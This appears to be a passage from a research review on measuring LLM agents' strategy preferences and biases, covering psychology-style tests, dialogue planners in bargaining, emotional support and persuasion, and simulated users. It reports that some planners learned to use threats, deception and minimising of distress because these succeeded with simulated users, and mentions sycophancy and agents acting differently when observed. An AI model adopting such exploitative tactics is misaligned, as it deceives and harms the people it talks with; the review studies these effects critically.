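Bini and colleagues compared generations and sizes more systematically, using a large recent model, a smaller recent model and a large older model from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama). "Recent" here means 2023 or 2024. Each of the twelve models answered 16 questions from classic psychology experiments, each 100 times. Six questions concern preferences about risk or delay, and ten concern beliefs, such as how far to trust a small sample.

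One preference question presents two hypothetical cases. In the first, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between $500 more for certain and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both cases offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure gain in the first case and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed this human pattern in all 100 answers, while Llama 3 70B took the safe option both times in all 100.

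These are the estimated changes in the shares of rational and human-like answers, in percentage points, after allowing for differences between families:

| | Preference questions: rational | Preference questions: human-like | Belief questions: rational | Belief questions: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent instead of older model | −23.1 | +27.3 | +40.9 | −33.3 |
| Large instead of smaller model | −33.1 | +21.6 (not significant) | +23.9 | −15.7 |

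For strategy choice, these opposite trends suggest checking separately whether an agent predicts the effects of its options correctly and which effects it favours.

The study asked each model six preference questions 100 times each, but the repeats added little evidence. For the four large recent models, all 100 answers fell into the same class in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and question. The effect of size is also hard to isolate. Llama 3 8B and 70B have similar architectures and training data, but most of the other models' parameter counts are unofficial estimates, and the study gives no count for GPT-4o, which it treats as the smaller version of GPT-4.

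"Rational" also has a narrow meaning in the preference questions. An agent that gambled in both versions of the $500 question would be consistent, and a taste for risk could explain its choices, but the study classifies that pattern as neither rational nor human-like. So a fall in rational answers doesn't always mean a rise in inconsistent ones.

Memory is another possible explanation. Textbooks that discuss these belief questions usually give the correct answer, while those that discuss the preference questions mostly describe what people choose. A model that remembered more of this literature would show both trends. Two tasks with less familiar material suggest that memory doesn't fully explain them. In one, models forecast the next value in a randomly generated series. The large models did this well, while the smaller ones overestimated how long past values would persist, as people do.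 In the other, models saw stock-price charts and decided how much to invest. The large models' choices depended more on visually striking price movements, a preference that the researchers count as human-like.

When the large models had to forecast five steps ahead instead of one, they made the human error too. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a result for large models will hold on a harder version of the same kind of question.

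### What tests of newer models show

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured preferences for a named list of strategies across several sizes of current frontier models, using an outside standard to judge each strategy's merit. No preference bias index seems to have been published for these models either. Most of the 2026 studies that include recent models are descriptive or address a related topic.

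*AcademiClaw* (2026) compared how six agents used their tools on the same tasks. File reading made up 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's tool calls and 2.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, while 74.3% of Gemini's calls ran shell commands. Gemini also had the lowest safety score. But a shell command can also read a file, so part of the gap in file reading may come from how the study labels the calls. The study also can't separate preference from skill, since an agent may choose the tools it handles well.

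In *CEO-Bench* (2026), agents ran a simulated company. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all ended their best runs with more cash than they started with, using different strategies. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol expanded fastest in one customer group, while Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base to the end. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 spread their actions more evenly across tools than the weaker Opus 4.7, which settled early on spending less and waiting. These runs show that very different choice distributions can succeed, though it would be risky to read much more into a few best runs.

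*OptimismBench* (2026) measured whether models' forecasts lean towards good or bad outcomes. This is a bias in belief, but it could easily affect which strategy an agent chooses. Among Anthropic's models, Haiku (the smallest) leaned towards optimism, while Sonnet (the middle one) and Opus (the largest) leaned towards pessimism, Sonnet more strongly. *OptimismBench* attributes this to differences in training, since size alone would predict a steady trend. In *HEART*, larger models were not consistently better at emotional support either. Claude 4.5 Haiku won 69.6% of comparisons and the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet won 62.9%, but Llama 3.1 won 24.2% at 405 billion parameters and only 13.8% at 70 billion.

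As discussed earlier, the response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured fell only weakly with model size, and larger models depended less on list order when choosing tools. This evidence doesn't support a general rule about size, so an evaluator has to test each model, and probably each new version of it.

### Four dialogue planners in three domains

Huang and colleagues made the fullest comparison across domains. They tested four dialogue planners, which are programs that choose an agent's next strategy in a conversation. PPDPP learns first by imitating human conversations, then from rewards in simulated ones. TRIP adds an estimate of what the user is thinking and trains against many kinds of simulated user. GDP-Zero searches simulated continuations before each move and needs no training. DPDP combines a fast learned policy with a search on difficult turns.

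The planners bargained over second-hand goods, comforted distressed people and asked for charity donations. GPT-4.1, LLaMA-70B or Qwen-32B played the roles in the conversations. For comparison, each model also picked strategies using a plain prompt. The researchers measured the entropy of the choices and the preference bias index B.

Comparing B across tasks requires dividing it by its maximum, √(K − 1), where K is the number of strategies, but the paper doesn't state K. *Strength Lies in Differences!* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TRIP, lists 11 strategies for bargaining and 10 for persuasion. *Planning Like Human* (2024), which introduced DPDP, uses the eight ESConv strategies for emotional support. With those lists, the maximum is 3.16 for bargaining, 3.00 for persuasion and 2.65 for emotional support. The table gives B with the scaled value in brackets.

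| | Bargaining | Emotional support | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 1.22 (0.39) | 1.38 (0.52) | 1.02 (0.34) |
| GPT-4.1, PPDPP | 1.64 (0.52) | 1.61 (0.61) | 2.92 (0.97) |
| GPT-4.1, TRIP | 1.87 (0.59) | 1.57 (0.59) | 1.39 (0.46) |
| GPT-4.1, GDP-Zero | 1.52 (0.48) | 1.20 (0.45) | 1.20 (0.40) |
| GPT-4.1, DPDP | 1.44 (0.46) | 1.32 (0.50) | 1.20 (0.40) |
| LLaMA-70B, plain prompt | 1.21 (0.38) | 1.54 (0.58) | 1.26 (0.42) |
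| LLaMA-70B, PPDPP | 2.69 (0.85) | 1.95 (0.74) | 2.46 (0.82) |
| LLaMA-70B, TRIP | 1.37 (0.43) | 2.00 (0.76) | 2.59 (0.86) |
| LLaMA-70B, GDP-Zero | 2.32 (0.73) | 1.42 (0.54) | 1.70 (0.57) |
| LLaMA-70B, DPDP | 2.18 (0.69) | 1.38 (0.52) | 1.70 (0.57) |
| Qwen-32B, plain prompt | 1.10 (0.35) | 0.73 (0.28) | 1.15 (0.38) |
| Qwen-32B, PPDPP | 2.59 (0.82) | 0.80 (0.30) | 2.12 (0.71) |
| Qwen-32B, TRIP | 1.65 (0.52) | 1.14 (0.43) | 1.59 (0.53) |
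| Qwen-32B, GDP-Zero | 1.90 (0.60) | 0.58 (0.22) | 1.09 (0.36) |
| Qwen-32B, DPDP | 1.89 (0.60) | 0.55 (0.21) | 1.25 (0.42) |

These TRIP figures are lower than those in the paper's main table, which shows TRIP with varied user personalities and the other planners without them. The table here shows all four planners without varied personalities.

The planners had a higher B than the plain prompt in 29 of the 36 comparisons. Six of the seven exceptions came from GDP-Zero and DPDP in emotional support. B was highest for PPDPP persuading with GPT-4.1, at 97% of the assumed ceiling. Its entropy was 0.26 bits, equivalent to about 1.2 equally used strategies, compared with 4.2 for the plain prompt.

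Scaling B can change which task looks worse. DPDP with GPT-4.1 has a higher B in bargaining than in emotional support, but a lower scaled value. Even the scaled values aren't directly comparable across tasks, because the zero point of B depends on how often each strategy is appropriate, and those frequencies surely differ between the two.

### Checking the entropies and the labels

The entropy of a choice among K strategies can't exceed log₂ K, which is 3.46 bits for bargaining, 3 for emotional support and 3.32 for persuasion with the lists above. Huang and colleagues also tested a prompt that asks the model to reason before choosing. With Qwen-32B, its entropy exceeded two of these limits, reaching 3.26 bits in emotional support and 4.08 in persuasion. Either the lists were longer than in the earlier papers, with at least 10 strategies for emotional support and 17 for persuasion, or the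 reported values aren't entropies of single choices in bits. An example conversation in the paper also uses strategy names that are not on Zhang and colleagues' bargaining list. The scaled values in the table are therefore provisional. With 17 strategies, for example, the ceiling of B would be 4, and PPDPP's most extreme score would be 73% of it instead of 97%.

The two measures also sometimes give conflicting results about whether bias rose or fell. In emotional support with GPT-4.1, GDP-Zero lowered B from 1.38 to 1.20, which looks like less bias, but entropy also fell, from 1.32 to 0.61 bits, which means a narrower set of strategies. This can happen because only B compares choices with labels.

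Kang and colleagues computed B from turns that had a gold label. A human supporter's choice can't serve as the label in a simulated conversation, because the planner's choices change what the user writes next and no supporter ever faced the same turn. Huang and colleagues describe B as a comparison of contextually appropriate with selected strategies, but they don't explain how they decided which strategy was appropriate. If a language model decided, B partly measures disagreement with that model. *HEART* found that model judges disagreeing with human raters tended to favour warm replies that weren't specific to the conversation. A judge with this tendency would probably label reassurance as appropriate too often. If the judge changed with the model under test, scores for the three models would not be comparable.

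### Where the planners' preferences come from

To find the source of the skew, Huang and colleagues gave separate models the roles of system (which speaks for the agent), user and critic (which judges success). Three models in three roles make 27 assignments per planner, or 324 experiments across four planners and three tasks. They then compared the planners' choice distributions between assignments with

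convergence = 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence,

so 1 means identical shares and lower values mean that changing the model mattered more.

When only the user model changed, convergence was 0.2 to 0.4 in bargaining and 0.1 to 0.3 in emotional support. When only the system model changed, it was usually between 0.5 and 0.7. For comparison, GPT-4's choices in the earlier worked example had a convergence of 0.77 with those of human supporters. But two planners that each favour only a few strategies can easily have very low convergence. If one uses strategy X 98% of the time and Y 2%, and the other does the reverse, their convergence is 0.14.

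Training the same planner twice might also produce different favourite strategies by chance, and the 324 experiments include no repeats. But chance would affect comparisons between system models just as much, and those results were far more alike, so the user model's large influence is believable. The critic's influence is less clear. The paper reports convergence ranging from 0.4 in persuasion to 0.8 in emotional support, then argues that critics should matter less in persuasion, although the lower convergence there indicates that they matter more.

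Simulated users can influence a planner without biasing it. If one simulated user responds well to questions and another to reassurance, a good planner should treat them differently. The planner becomes biased when it learns to exploit reactions that real people don't have. Huang and colleagues didn't compare the simulated users with real ones, so this part of their argument needs other evidence.

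*PRISM-X* (2026) found that models gave more sycophantic, more specific and more opinionated replies to simulated users than to humans, partly because the simulated users wrote differently. Zhang and colleagues compared their own simulated users with ten real ones and found the simulated replies more natural in 34% of multi-turn comparisons and less natural in 15%. But a natural reply can still be unrealistic, and training a planner requires simulated people who give in to pressure about as often as real people do.

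The choice of simulated user doesn't always matter so much. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) repeated its negotiation tests with three agent models and three user models, and its findings on payouts and misconduct held for all of them. In those tests, the simulated user was the agent's client rather than the person it had to persuade, and the agents weren't learning from the conversations. The choice probably matters most when an agent trains on the simulated user's reactions.

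### Varied users and worse tactics

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by training against more varied users. They built the users' personalities with Zhang and colleagues' method, which combines a personality trait with a decision-making style. B rose in all 36 combinations of planner, model and task, by 0.28 on average. Huang and colleagues present this as making the bias worse, but they also report that the increases weren't statistically significant.

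B rose in all 36 comparisons, which would be nearly impossible by luck if the comparisons were independent. But they share models, tasks and personalities, so it's hard to know how much weight the pattern deserves. The safest reading is that varied personalities didn't reduce B and may have increased it slightly. The researchers' explanation is that a simulated user with a fixed personality reacts in a stereotyped way that the planner can exploit, but nobody has tested this directly.

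In simulations using GPT-4.1, Huang and colleagues observed that two planners came to use more threats, minimising and deception over ten rounds of training because these strategies succeeded with the simulated users. In emotional support, success meant that the simulated person reported feeling better or having the problem resolved, so a planner could succeed by brushing the problem aside.

But the label "threat" covers some mild behaviour. In the paper's example, a buyer bargaining over a sofa and loveseat warns that the seller may end up paying movers if there is no sale, and later gives an ultimatum of $420 or no deal. The seller had already come down to $430, and accepts. Many people would call this ordinary hard bargaining. The rising trend is still worrying, especially for deception and for minimising someone's distress, but how serious it is depends on how many of the labelled moves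 would have harmed a real person.

Huang and colleagues also conclude that larger models amplify the bias, but their experiment can't show this because it includes one model from each family, so size, training data and training method all change together. Averaged over the planners and tasks in the table, B is 1.98 for LLaMA-70B and 1.43 for Qwen-32B, but these models differ in developer as well as size. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.1. Testing the claim would take models of several sizes from one family, with the same user and critic models throughout.

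### Whether a tendency carries over

A model's tendency can change even within one domain. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), OpenAI's o3 conceded less than the other frontier models as a buyer and more than they did as a seller, so testing it only as a buyer would have given the wrong impression of how it behaves as a seller.

An agent's results also depend on its opponent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that Qwen sellers kept 33.6% of the gains from a deal against GPT-5.2 buyers and 21.0% against Gemini buyers. Each figure describes a pair of agents, so an evaluator who wants to describe a single agent needs to test it against several opponents.

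Some tendencies hold across domains. *OptimismBench* covered six, including health, business and public policy. Five of the six models it compared leaned in the same direction in every domain, and the sixth did so in all but one, where its lean was close to zero. The strength of the lean varied much more. GPT-5.4-mini's lean towards optimism was 9.4 for academic questions and 19.9 for health. A measured tendency may therefore predict the direction of a model's lean in a new domain fairly well but its size poorly.

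Mammadli and colleagues found that models in the same family had somewhat similar styles, as most Granite and Mistral models cooperated in a pricing and production game while Llama and Qwen models competed. Models' rankings varied between games, with Llama 3.3 70B coming first in the pricing and production game but second to last in Chicken.

### What has to be rebuilt

The methods differ in how much work they need in a new domain.

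| Method | What evaluators must rebuild | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distributions | List of strategies, labelling rules, reference shares | Distance formulas and the calculation of chance error |
| Interchangeable options | Sets of options that do the same job | Rotation of the list, and the indices after adjusting for its length |
| Expert labels | Labels or acceptable sets, and experts who know the field | F1, kappa and the comparison with random choice |
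| Bradley–Terry index | Labels and a chosen reference mix | The formula, with B divided by √(K − 1) |
| Item response models | Merits or item parameters, and anchors | The model and the tests of invariance |
| Ideal bands | A band for each item | The rubric for the tendency and the formula |

Interchangeable options give the cleanest measurement but may be the hardest to apply across domains, because replies to a grieving person, for example, are hardly ever equivalent in the way that weather services can be. Expert labels work in most fields but take the most effort to recreate for a new one, since a counsellor's judgement is little help in a price negotiation.

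Bands probably transfer best across domains, because the same rubric for risk aversion can describe a purchase or a medical decision. The only direct evidence of this is the small gain in prediction on unseen benchmarks reported earlier, and that gain was in predicting task success, not the choice of strategies.

Linking two domains is harder than linking two groups of models, because a bargaining test and a counselling test share no items that could serve as anchors. The usual substitute is to give both tests to the same agents. If the agents that ask the most questions when bargaining also ask the most when counselling, after adjusting for what each situation called for, they may have a general tendency to ask. This correlation can't show whether a particular agent favours questions more strongly in one domain than in the other. That comparison needs a zero point that means the same thing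 in both domains, such as the log-odds that an expert in each field would ask a question.
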